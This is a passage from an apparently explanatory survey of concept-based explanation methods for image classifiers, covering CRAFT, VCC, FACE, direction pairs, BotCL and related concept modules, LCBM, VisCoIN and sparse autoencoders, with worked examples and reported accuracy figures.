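| Saliency, a simple gradient heatmap | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The husky-or-wolf network had a bias for participants to discover. Those given CRAFT's explanations predicted its answers with about 94% accuracy on average, compared with 62% for those given no explanations. On the leaf task, CRAFT was barely better than the simplest heatmap. The fox task was meant to test whether people could understand complicated errors, and every concept method scored below 1 on it. CRAFT therefore seems most useful when a network follows a simple rule that people haven't noticed.

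A separate study tested concept splitting with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept of the same category. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Laypeople's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted better with a concept or its sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. Splitting seems to make concepts more coherent, but only slightly easier to recognise.

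### Linking concepts across layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) measures how much a sub-concept contributes to the concept above it, which CRAFT's splitting procedure doesn't do. It presents the result as a graph that runs from early layers to the final category.

VCC segments images by the network's activations rather than by colour. It starts at the highest chosen layer, groups positions with similar activations, and then subdivides each region using the layer below, so the segments match what each layer can detect. In a ResNet-50, they covered 4% of the image on average at the first of four layers and 48% at the last, while ACE's covered about 2% throughout. VCC then blanks out everything outside each segment, passes the masked image through the network, and clusters the activations at each layer with k-means.

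To link an early concept, such as "wheel", to a later one, such as "wheel on the road", VCC computes a direction for "wheel" with TCAV's procedure. For each example of "wheel on the road", it then checks whether a tiny step in the wheel direction would move the later activations closer to the centre of that cluster. The strength of the link is the fraction of examples for which it would, so even a small effect has a strength of 1 if it occurs in every example.

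Kowal and colleagues found that the number of concepts per category peaked at around 20, about 30–40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background. Those counts depend partly on how VCC prunes its clusters, so the overall pattern is more informative than the number 20. In the graph for a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had labelled "rickshaw", the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer on, which probably caused the error.

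As a check, the researchers subtracted a random concept at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the network uses at least some of the concept directions. However, computing the graph for one category takes 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers.

### Factorising without changing the prediction

NMF is fitted to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible, but even a small error can change a class score substantially if the classifier gives it a large weight. An error of 0.1 in a channel with a weight of 50 shifts the score by 5. *FACE* shows that this happens in practice. It took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from CRAFT's concepts, and passed these to the classifier. The network then classified only 40% of the images in the category "train" correctly.

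FACE (faithful automatic concept extraction) adds a penalty for changing the network's output:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

Here p is the network's list of category probabilities for the original activations, and q is the list for the rebuilt ones. The KL divergence is zero when the two lists match and grows as they move apart. λ sets the weight of the divergence. XNN had already combined these two aims in 2017.

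With the penalty, accuracy on the rebuilt activations was 100% in every category shown. The concepts also changed; for rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. On ImageNet, the average divergence fell from 0.400 to 0.221 for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, but only from 0.240 to 0.220 for ResNet-34. Even a divergence of 0.22 guarantees only that the probabilities differ by no more than 0.66 in total, where the maximum is 2.

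*FACE* also reports that accuracy falls faster when its most important concepts are removed than when CRAFT's are, with deletion scores of 0.891 and 0.752 respectively for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score would also improve if the penalty pushed most of the evidence for a category into a single concept. Importance was indeed more concentrated in FACE's top concepts than in CRAFT's. Nobody has yet tested whether people understand FACE's concepts better than CRAFT's.

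### Reading and writing a concept

The methods described so far give each concept one direction. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) argue that a concept needs both an encoding direction, along which the network writes the concept into its activations, and a decoding direction, used to read it back out.

The two differ when something unrelated overlaps with the concept. Suppose the network writes "beak" along s = (1, 0) and brightness along d = (1, 1). A cell with beak strength α and brightness β then has the activations

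$$x = \alpha s + \beta d = (\alpha + \beta,\ \beta)$$

The dot product with the beak direction s gives α + β, the amount of beak plus the brightness, so a bright cell can score highly even if it contains no beak. The dot product with w = (1, −1) gives exactly α. But w is the wrong direction for adding a beak. Since w = 2s − d, a step along it adds two units of beak and removes one of brightness. This affects TCAV, which takes a direction suited to measuring a concept and uses it to estimate the effect of adding more of that concept.

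The method learns a set of detectors, each with a decoding direction and a threshold. It encourages every cell to activate only a few detectors, and those decisively, and penalises detectors that fire almost everywhere or almost never. To find the encoding direction, it takes the cells where a detector fires and measures how each channel varies with the detector's reading z:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, z)}{\operatorname{var}(z)}$$

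In the beak example, as long as brightness varies independently of beaks, this gives (1, 0), the correct answer.

A step called uncertainty region alignment uses the network's own weights. It shifts an image's activations to a point where every detector is exactly on its decision boundary, then runs them through the rest of the network. Training rewards directions for which the network's output is also as uncertain as possible. This assumes that if the detectors cover the evidence the network uses, making all of that evidence ambiguous should make the output uncertain too. The assumption is plausible, but a network could also have a default answer when the evidence is ambiguous.

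Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic eight-dimensional activations with three known concepts and two sources of interference. Its detectors identified all three concepts perfectly, and its encoding directions matched the true ones. The error in the concept strengths, which ranged from 0 to 5, was 0.06. NMF could not have solved this problem because some of the true directions had negative entries, nor could principal component analysis (PCA), because it requires perpendicular directions. The researchers inferred this from the mathematics and did not run the comparison. They generated the data from the same model that the method assumes, which favoured the method.

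On real networks, they named each detector after the labelled concept it matched best. Precision is the share of cells flagged by a detector that really contain its concept. Influence measures how consistently a step along a direction changes the category probabilities, averaged over all directions and categories. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, with 448 directions:

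| Method | Precision | Cells covered by at least one concept | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 75% | 0.73 |
| NMF | 0.67 | 51% | 0.69 |
| Direction pairs, alignment by the shortest shift | 0.83 | 86% | 0.59 |
| Direction pairs, alignment along encoding directions | 0.82 | 86% | 0.61 |

The direction pairs gave much cleaner concepts, but these had less influence on the network. Of the five networks tested, only VGG-16 was more sensitive to the direction pairs than to the alternatives, and on that network the pairs were no more precise than NMF. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a clean concept affects only a few categories, while a muddled direction affects many. This explanation is reasonable because the sensitivity measure averages over all categories. Still, users who choose the method with the most readable concepts may get directions that matter less to the network.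 The results also don't show how the direction pairs compare with CRAFT, because the researchers ran NMF on all categories together and set it to extract hundreds of concepts.

Their clearest evidence comes from a small network that they trained to recognise chess pieces, with the word "rook" stamped on half of the rook images. When they stamped it on every test image, the network classified them all as rooks, with 34% accuracy. With six concepts, the method found the watermark without any prior information about it, and its encoding direction was almost identical to one computed from labels. Subtracting the watermark along that direction raised accuracy to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93% to 92%. Subtracting along the decoding direction didn't help, which supports the claim that reading and writing a concept need different directions. Nine out of ten random directions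 didn't help either.

### The number of concepts

Users of these methods usually have to choose how many concepts to look for. The original ACE experiments used 25 clusters, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 by default and lets the user change the number.

With NMF, changing the number of concepts can change every concept. In the three-fragment example, the best single concept is roughly (1, 1.8, 2.8), which is neither of the original two. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues point out in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that users of CRAFT choose the number by looking at the results. This encourages them to stop when the concepts match their expectations.

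Bianchi and colleagues automate the choice of how many concepts to extract. Their method tries between 7 and 20 concepts, keeps the set whose example images have the most similar activations, then discards incoherent concepts and merges near-duplicates. This left 4 to 12 concepts per category. The method makes the choice repeatable, but it still depends on thresholds the researchers set, and it selects concepts for coherence rather than for whether the network uses them.

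### Unfamiliar fragments

Networks learn from whole photographs or large pieces of them, so a small fragment enlarged to full size may produce activations that no ordinary image would. ACE's grey filling makes this worse. CRAFT avoids the filling, but Bianchi and colleagues note that its random crops can cut a concept in two or land on regions the network ignores. Their method instead crops around regions with high activations and keeps each crop's original size and shape.

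Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, extract concepts from whole images rather than fragments. They weight the activations at each position by that position's contribution to the category's score, then apply NMF. To test the resulting four concepts, they find a crop that matches each concept but that the network assigns to another category, then stack the four crops into one image. A ResNet-50 assigned the stacked image to the target category for 911 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For "basketball", a crop of a numbered jersey and one of feet on a hall floor were enough to produce 87% confidence, which fits ACE's finding about jerseys. However, the test still uses fragments, and a stack of four crops is an unusual image.

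### Different runs

Finding the best factorisation is computationally intractable in general, so programs start from an initial guess and improve U and W in turn until the factorisation stops improving. Different initial guesses can lead to different concepts.

Sometimes there is no single best answer. Suppose the only fragments were (2, 3, 5) and (3, 2, 5). You could rebuild them from (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), as before, or treat each fragment as a concept of its own. Both solutions are exact and contain no negative numbers. The earlier example ruled out such alternatives because its first two fragments each contained a single concept, but real crops of a wheel nearly always include some road or bodywork too.

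Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique, but find the low variance between runs reassuring. The experiments they cite measured how the network's output changed as concepts were removed or restored. Similar scores don't establish that the runs found the same concepts, because two different sets of concepts can rebuild the same activations equally well.

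## Modules that learn concepts while learning the task

Clustering and factorisation find concepts in a network that has already learned its task. Other modules learn the concepts and the classification together, without any concept labels. The classifier receives only a few dozen concept scores, so training has to make those scores measure properties that distinguish the categories.

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced an early design of this kind, the self-explaining neural network (SENN), in 2018. One part of SENN computes concept values hᵢ from the image, and another computes a relevance θᵢ for each concept. A category's score is the sum of the products θᵢhᵢ. The relevances depend on the image, so the same concept can support a category in one photograph and count against it in another. A penalty keeps the explanation from changing abruptly between similar images, and a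 decoder has to rebuild the image from the concept values. Sinha and Zhang attribute SENN's lower accuracy to these restrictions. SENN's concepts also describe the whole image, so they have no location.

### BotCL

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced BotCL, a module that locates each concept in the image. BotCL is based on slot attention, a technique for dividing an image among a small set of vectors called slots. It has one such vector per concept, called a prototype, which it learns during training and then uses for every image. The module compares each prototype with every cell of the activation grid and gathers features from the cells that match.

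A photograph of a bird goes through four steps:

1. A pretrained ResNet-18 turns the photograph into a grid with 512 numbers per cell. An extra layer reduces these to 128, and BotCL adds a code for each cell's position.
2. Small networks transform the prototype and the cells, and a dot product measures how well they match. After normalisation, each concept has an attention map with a value between 0 and 1 in every cell.
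3. BotCL adds up the map and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result below 1. If two cells over the beak have values of 0.9 and 0.8 and the rest are zero, the concept's score is tanh(1.7), or about 0.94.
4. A linear classifier computes each species' score from the concept scores alone. With 50 concepts and 200 species, it has 10,000 weights, and each one shows how strongly a concept counts for or against a species.

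The classification loss alone would accept any scores that separate the species. BotCL therefore adds four more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.1\,L_{R} + 0.01\,L_{\text{con}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{dis}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{qua}}$$

The term L_R comes in two versions. In the reconstruction version, a decoder has to redraw the image from the concept scores. This works for handwritten digits, whose strokes appear in predictable places, but fifty numbers can't describe the layout of a photograph. For photographs, Wang and colleagues use a contrast term, which compares the scores of two images. It first rescales the scores from 0–1 to −1–1, with t̂ = 2t − 1, and then charges

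$$-\log \sigma(\hat t \cdot \hat t') \ \text{ for the same category}, \qquad -\log\left(1 - \sigma(\hat t \cdot \hat t')\right) \ \text{ for different categories}$$

where σ squashes any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three concepts and both images have the scores (1, 1, 0). The dot product is 3, so the penalty is 0.05 if the birds belong to the same species and 3.05 if they don't. If the second image had (1, 0, 1) instead, the penalties would be 1.31 and 0.31.

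The consistency term, L_con, compares the image features under a concept's attention map across the images where the concept is active. Without it, one concept could mark beaks in some photographs and feet in others. The distinctness term, L_dis, penalises pairs of concepts with similar average features, since otherwise several concepts could mark the same beak. L_qua pushes every score towards 0 or 1, which limits but does not eliminate the extra information that intermediate values can carry. When Wang and colleagues increased the weight of L_qua, accuracy fell, which they attribute to the loss of details such as how much of the image a concept covers.

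These are the accuracies they report, with ImageNet reduced to its first 200 categories:

| Model | Birds | ImageNet | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% |
| BotCL with contrast | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| BotCL with reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% |
| Concepts from k-means | 6.3% | 42.7% | 78.1% |

The last row uses clusters of activations as concepts, with the same kind of classifier on top. Learning the concepts for the task makes them far more useful for it. But BotCL falls behind the ordinary network above 200 categories, and users have to tune the number of concepts for each dataset, because too few reduce accuracy and too many can make training fail.

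Removing a concept can show what it does. When Wang and colleagues set the concept for the vertical stroke of a 9 to zero, the decoder drew something like a 0. They also searched for the images whose concept scores were most similar to those of a yellow-headed blackbird. Without the "yellow head" concept, the search returned more birds with black heads, but removing the "feet" concept changed nothing, since nearly all the birds have feet.

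The accuracy figures don't establish that the concepts are parts of birds, though. A linear classifier could separate 200 species using only ten on-off scores. There are 252 ways to switch on five scores out of ten, so each species could have its own combination, and a score might mean only "one of these hundred species". The contrast term does little to prevent this, because it uses the category labels and penalises two species for sharing most of their concepts even if they look alike. The consistency and distinctness terms discourage such codes, but Wang and colleagues found that they hardly affect accuracy on photographs. They concluded that the choice of concepts may be highly arbitrary, since different sets can classify about equally well.

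A user study provides better evidence. Participants saw the attention maps for a concept and chose a phrase to describe it, or "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. On the bird photographs, they found something consistent 87% of the time, compared with 95% for concepts the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. But even when a concept is easy to describe, its score can encode other things too. On artificial images with planted shapes, for instance, BotCL's concepts tended to cover more than one shape.

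### The 2025 improvement

In *Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification* (*Sensors*, 2025), Cheng, Niu and colleagues add a second path to BotCL and call the result E-BotCL. One path receives the image features unchanged, and the other receives a copy with some values randomly removed. The module is trained to make the concept vectors from one path predict those from the other, so a concept should survive small disturbances.

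E-BotCL's accuracy was almost the same as BotCL's, at 72.6% against 72.5% on birds and 77.0% against 76.8% on ImageNet. It took 107 minutes to train, compared with 65 for BotCL. The concepts seem to have changed much more. With 20 concepts, three of BotCL's were not active on any image, while all of E-BotCL's were active on at least one. In the user study, participants found something consistent in 100% of E-BotCL's concepts and 39% of BotCL's.

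That 39% is hard to reconcile with the 87% in the original study. Cheng and colleagues trained their own copy of BotCL, and its inactive concepts probably account for part of the difference. Their 100% also exceeds what hand-marked concepts achieved in the earlier study, which suggests the two studies' scales aren't comparable. An improvement is believable, but its size is not well established.

### Slots that compete

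In the original form of slot attention, the slots compete for each part of the image. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2024) uses this form in a module that replaces the final classifier of a transformer or a convolutional network. The module computes the dot product of each patch with every slot, then applies a softmax across the slots, so that their shares of the patch add up to 1. If two slots had dot products of 2 and 0 with a patch, they would receive 88% and 12% of it. Each slot then takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares, a small recurrent network updates the slot with that average, and the process repeats. A slot that starts with slightly higher dot products with beak patches than the other slots have can therefore end up with most of those patches.

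In a second stage, each patch draws on the updated slots, and the module averages the results into a score for each category. This score is a sum over concepts of each concept's share of attention times a weight. Because this sum is what produces the answer, Hong and colleagues call these explanations "faithful by design". However, the weights come from the slots, which change with every image, so the same amount of a concept can count differently in two photographs, as in SENN. A slot may also contain more than its concept's name suggests.

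When the module learns without concept labels, the only extra loss penalises spreading attention over many concepts. It reached 90.9% accuracy on birds this way, compared with 91.2% when it also learned from concept labels. Its backbone had 197 million parameters, far more than BotCL's ResNet-18, so comparing its accuracy with BotCL's 74.0% is a poor test of the modules. On 200 ImageNet categories with a small transformer, the best version reached 83.7%, compared with 83.3% for the transformer alone and 76.3% for the version with the original slot attention. The better versions use variants of slot attention that address a known weakness, the random starting values of the slots.

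Some of the learned concepts look like single parts, such as the mouths of sharks, but others don't. One bird concept covers the beak, eyes and tail, and an ImageNet concept picks out hens by highlighting the background around them.

*Bi-ICE* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the return path from concepts to image features more explicit. As above, the concept vectors first compete for the patches and are updated. The module then rebuilds each patch vector as a weighted mixture of concept vectors and sends the rebuilt patches to a linear classifier. The concepts thus feed back into the network only at its last stage.

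A fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on the full ImageNet with Bi-ICE and 76.1% without it. On birds, it scored 79.4% both without Bi-ICE and with a version that had no concept labels. A large vision transformer improved from 87.7% to 90.1% with Bi-ICE. Hong and colleagues then added concepts one at a time for 50 bird species. Accuracy rose faster when they started with the concepts the module rated most important than when they used a random order, so the ratings describe how the combined model works.

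They also tracked the concept vectors during training. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), the vectors were mixed together, but by epoch 50 they had separated into clusters for beaks, legs and other parts. The backbone was being trained at the same time, so the module may have helped to create these clusters.

### A separate path for the explanation

All the modules so far make the prediction depend on the concepts. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the ordinary classifier and adds a single layer that computes concept scores from the backbone's output. A second classifier predicts the category from those scores, and a loss term penalises any difference between the two classifiers' predictions. A decoder also learns to rebuild the image from the concepts. All the parts are trained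 together, and the decoder can be discarded afterwards.

The published accuracy comes from the ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, with 100 concepts and a ResNet-18 backbone, this classifier reached 65.1%, while the one using only the concepts reached 59.7%. The two agreed on 90.2% of images. On birds, without concept labels, the ordinary classifier reached 63.1% and the concept-only classifier 61.5%, and they agreed on 97.5% of images. When other researchers retested the method on birds at a higher resolution, the concept-only classifier reached 51.8%, so the small gap between the two classifiers doesn't seem to carry over to every setting.

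The loss term trains the second classifier to imitate the network, but it can also make the network easier to imitate. The 97.5% agreement is therefore weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems. It applies to the jointly trained network and might be much lower for the network before joint training.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, Sarkar and colleagues used ten concepts and found that each one corresponded to a single category. They attribute this to the lack of shared features between the categories. A simpler explanation is that, with as many concepts as categories, the module could assign one concept to each category. The module did learn shared concepts on ImageNet, where there were ten times as many categories as concepts. For example, tigers and cheetahs activated the same concept.

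Removing the decoder raised accuracy slightly but made the concepts worse. The images that most activated each concept no longer had anything obvious in common.

### Concepts with more room

A bottleneck of single numbers can hold back accuracy when there are few concepts and many categories. LCBM, the learnable concept-based model, addresses this by giving each concept 128 numbers as well as an on-off score. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, published it in June 2025. (The sparse-autoencoder bottleneck by De Santis, Tong and colleagues is separate work.)

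The backbone is frozen. For each concept, a small network turns the backbone's output into a vector of 128 numbers, and the dot product of this vector with the concept's prototype determines the probability that the concept is present. The model draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. If it draws a 1, another small network uses the vector to compute the weight the concept contributes to each category. Training rewards correct classification and accurate reconstruction of the image, and it keeps each concept active in a fixed share of images, for example 20%. This target applies to the average over a batch, because applying it to each image separately would make the model assign every concept a probability of 20% in every image, when the probability should be close to 0 or 1.

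With a ResNet-18 backbone, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | LCBM | BotCL with contrast | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| Birds (200 species) | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 51.1% | 44.8% |
| Skin lesions (4 categories) | 14 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.7% | 76.8% |
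| Sum of two handwritten digits | 10 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 44.8% | 59.6% |

On birds, LCBM is more than seven points behind the ordinary network, although De Santis and colleagues write that it always stays within 1–2%. BotCL scores 51.1% on birds, far below the 74.0% in its own paper, so the training set-up evidently matters a great deal. The gaps narrowed with a transformer backbone, and on birds LCBM reached 78.1%, BotCL 75.5% and SENN 70.0%.

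LCBM's concepts also matched human labels better. The F1 score, which is 1 when a concept is active on exactly the images with the matching label, was 0.55 on birds, compared with 0.41 for SENN and 0.37 for BotCL. In the digit task, LCBM was trained only on the sum of each pair, yet its ten concepts matched the ten digits with an F1 score of 0.81. This is perhaps the best evidence that a module can learn sensible concepts from a task without concept labels. However, the task is unusually favourable, since identifying the digits is by far the simplest way to calculate the sums. In a study with 72 participants, people spotted an image that didn't belong to a concept up to 25 percentage points more often with LCBM than with BotCL.

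Using a vector for each concept makes LCBM's predictions harder to interpret. Thirty concepts with 128 numbers each make 3,840 numbers, several times the 512 that ResNet-18 passes to its classifier. Once a concept is on, the classifier can use anything in its vector. A user sees only "wing: present", but the prediction may depend on the wing's colour, the bird's size or something unrelated to wings. The gains over BotCL and SENN therefore don't show that LCBM found better concepts for classification, because it also passes far more numbers to its classifier than they do.

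### Drawing a concept with an image generator

Most of these modules present a concept as a row of images that activate it strongly, and the viewer has to guess what they have in common. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, change the concept and show the effect on a picture instead. Their system, VisCoIN, connects a frozen classifier to a frozen image generator, StyleGAN2. It trains three small parts between and beside them:

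- One reads several of the classifier's hidden layers and computes up to 256 concept maps of 3 × 3 cells.
- Another predicts the category from the pooled maps with a linear classifier. Its target is the frozen classifier's output rather than the true label.
- A translator converts the maps into the numbers that control the generator, which then redraws the image.

To display a concept, VisCoIN multiplies its activation by up to about four and redraws the image. Amplifying one concept enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. Amplifying another gave a face both a squint and more of a beard, so the concept evidently mixed two features.

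On birds, VisCoIN's redrawn images were closer to the originals than those of FLINT, an earlier concept network, on a measure of perceived similarity (a distance of 0.545 against 0.712). As a collection, they also resembled real photographs much more, with an FID of 15.9 against 53.2, where lower is better. But VisCoIN's pixel-by-pixel error was higher, at 0.161 against 0.113, so the generator produces realistic birds that don't always closely match the ones in the photographs.

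These results measure fidelity to the image, and the closest figures for fidelity to the classifier are the accuracies. On birds, accuracy was 79.4% from the concepts and 80.6% from the original classifier. On 196 car models, it was 79.9% and 82.3%. Parekh and colleagues also set the most relevant concepts to zero and redrew the bird images. The median drop in the predicted species' probability was 0.25, compared with 0.03 when they removed the same number of random concepts. These probabilities came from VisCoIN's own concept classifier, so the test shows that the concepts affect VisCoIN's predictions and, less directly, that they affect the frozen network's.

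The pictures also contain information from outside the concepts. Concept maps alone did not rebuild the images well enough, so the model also uses a "supporting" representation that plays no role in the prediction. It controls five of the generator's 14 sets of numbers, mainly affecting the overall layout and the finest detail. It stays fixed while a concept changes, so the difference between two pictures still comes from the concept. But how that difference looks depends on the generator, which has learned which features of birds usually occur together. If red eyes and dark feathers often occur together, strengthening "red eye" could darken the feathers too.

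### Spurious and ambiguous concepts

Training on category labels alone encourages a module to learn whatever predicts the category in the training images. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment with dashboard-camera images in which SENN-style concepts mostly captured the background and missed red lights and stop lights. Adding a contrastive loss helped somewhat. Such spurious concepts may still explain the model accurately. If the model does rely on the background, a user needs to know, and a loss that favours tidier concepts could hide that reliance.

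A concept can also be real but ambiguous, so that people misread it. In one example from LCBM's user study, participants had to find the odd image in a set of five, and the correct answer was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone could choose correctly and still have the wrong idea of the concept. BotCL's attention maps narrow the possibilities by showing where to look, but like other heatmaps they can't distinguish colour from shape.

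Sinha and Zhang also report that images of the same category often activate completely different concepts, even when accuracy is good. BotCL's contrast term directly discourages this, but a module can satisfy that term by encoding the species, as the example with ten scores showed.

### Does the module invent its concepts?

The main objection to these designs is that they can create concepts the original network never had. Joint training can change the backbone to suit the module, and the loss terms favour sparse, distinct and consistent concepts, even if the original network's concepts lacked these properties. The new classifier may also use the original network's concepts differently.

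The comparison between BotCL and E-BotCL supports this objection. They use the same type of backbone and the same images, and their accuracy on birds differs by only 0.1 points. According to Cheng and colleagues, several concepts never activate in one model, while all of them activate in the other. If changing the loss can alter the concepts this much with so little effect on accuracy, the concepts must depend on more than the task and the pretrained network.

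The objection matters less to someone who plans to deploy BotCL itself than to someone explaining a network already in use. Both still need to check that the scores mean what they appear to mean.

Freezing the backbone and measuring fidelity, the usual safeguards, don't rule out concepts that the original network never computed. LCBM passes the frozen backbone's activations through a separate small network for each concept, and VisCoIN adds several layers of its own. These layers can combine features that the backbone kept apart. For example, a backbone might represent "red wing patch" and "black body" separately, and a module could merge them into "male blackbird in breeding plumage".

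Fidelity is supposed to catch such differences, but there is less evidence for it. LCBM learns from the true labels, so its accuracy doesn't establish that it reproduces any existing classifier's decisions. Sarkar and colleagues measured agreement directly, but with a network that had trained alongside the module. VisCoIN comes closest to demonstrating fidelity to an existing classifier, since it freezes the classifier and learns from its outputs. However, the two models' accuracies on birds, 80.6% and 79.4%, guarantee agreement on only 60% of the images. Actual agreement is probably much higher, because VisCoIN learns to imitate the classifier, but its extra layers leave it as free as XNN to reach those answers by a different computation.

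## Sparse autoencoders as concept extractors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns concepts by rebuilding a frozen network's activations from a few dictionary entries, without a task or category labels. Unlike most factorisation methods, it covers all categories at once, and its dictionary usually has several times more entries than the network has channels. The dictionary is this large because of a hypothesis about how networks store concepts. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that hypothesis argued that it was a mistake.

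### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single unit of a network, which in a convolutional network means one channel. Some neurons respond to roughly one concept, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of neurons like this, finding a network's concepts requires a separate module.

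The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in small artificial networks. According to the hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Two neurons, for example, have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three concepts at angles of 120°:

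$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero correctly leaves only the first concept. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts.

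*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, compares ways of recovering concepts from neuron activations. In theoretical models, a single linear map that works for every combination of concepts needs a number of neurons nearly proportional to the square of the number of concepts present at once. Searching for the fewest concepts that explain the activations can succeed with a number of neurons proportional to the number of concepts present. Because this search is slow, an SAE replaces it with one linear map followed by a cut-off, and may therefore miss concepts that a full search would find.

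A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). There are as many neurons as concepts and the directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but the first neuron responds equally to both concepts.

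### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations a into concept scores z, and the decoder turns the scores back into activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(a - b) + e\big), \qquad \hat a = Dz + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. E and D are tables of learned weights, while b and e are learned offsets. Each column of D is one dictionary entry, which is a concept direction. Training minimises

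$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the concept scores, and λ sets its weight. Developers usually fix the length of each dictionary entry at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every score and doubling every entry.

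An SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so it can learn one direction for reading a concept and another for writing it. Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of direction.

The penalty also lowers the scores. If an entry matches the activations exactly and its true strength is s, training chooses the score z that minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 2 gets a score of 1.75, and a concept weaker than 0.25 gets a score of zero and is left out of the explanation.

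### How the penalty merges concepts

Suppose the network writes "red wing patch" along (1, 0) and "black body" along (0, 1), and that a photograph of a blackbird has the activations (2, 1). An SAE could rebuild them exactly in two ways:

- from the two separate entries, with scores of 2 and 1, at a sparsity cost of 3
- from the single entry (2, 1)/√5, with a score of √5, at a cost of about 2.24

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the total loss is lower with the single entry. If the two concepts always occur together in this ratio, merging them does not increase the loss on any training image. The SAE will learn one concept, perhaps "male blackbird", where the network had two. The mistake matters when somebody applies the module to a bird with a red patch and a brown body.

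Merging can happen even when one concept sometimes occurs without the other. Suppose the first direction now stands for "bird" and the second for "red wing patch", which occurs only on birds. Plain birds have the activations (2, 0) and red-winged birds (2, 1). A dictionary with the correct entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a sparsity penalty of 2 for plain birds and 3 for red-winged birds. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (2, 1)/√5 reconstructs the activations just as exactly, and its penalties are lower overall, at 2 and 2.24. But its "bird" entry is inactive for red-winged birds. Researchers call this feature absorption. It is a serious fault in an explanation because the top images for the "bird" entry would all be birds, and nobody looking at them would suspect the exception.

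### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

**TopK** drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses the number of active concepts directly and the remaining scores no longer shrink. Training still favors merging concepts, because a merged entry uses one of the k places instead of two.

However, TopK keeps k scores for every patch, whether it shows a clear sky or a crowded street. **BatchTopK** instead keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, so the number kept can vary by patch. Suppose k is 2 and two patches have the scores (5, 4, 3) and (1, 0.5, 0.2). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first patch and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1.

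**Matryoshka** SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the reconstruction term. The first few entries have to rebuild the activations as well as they can without the others, then a longer list has to do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

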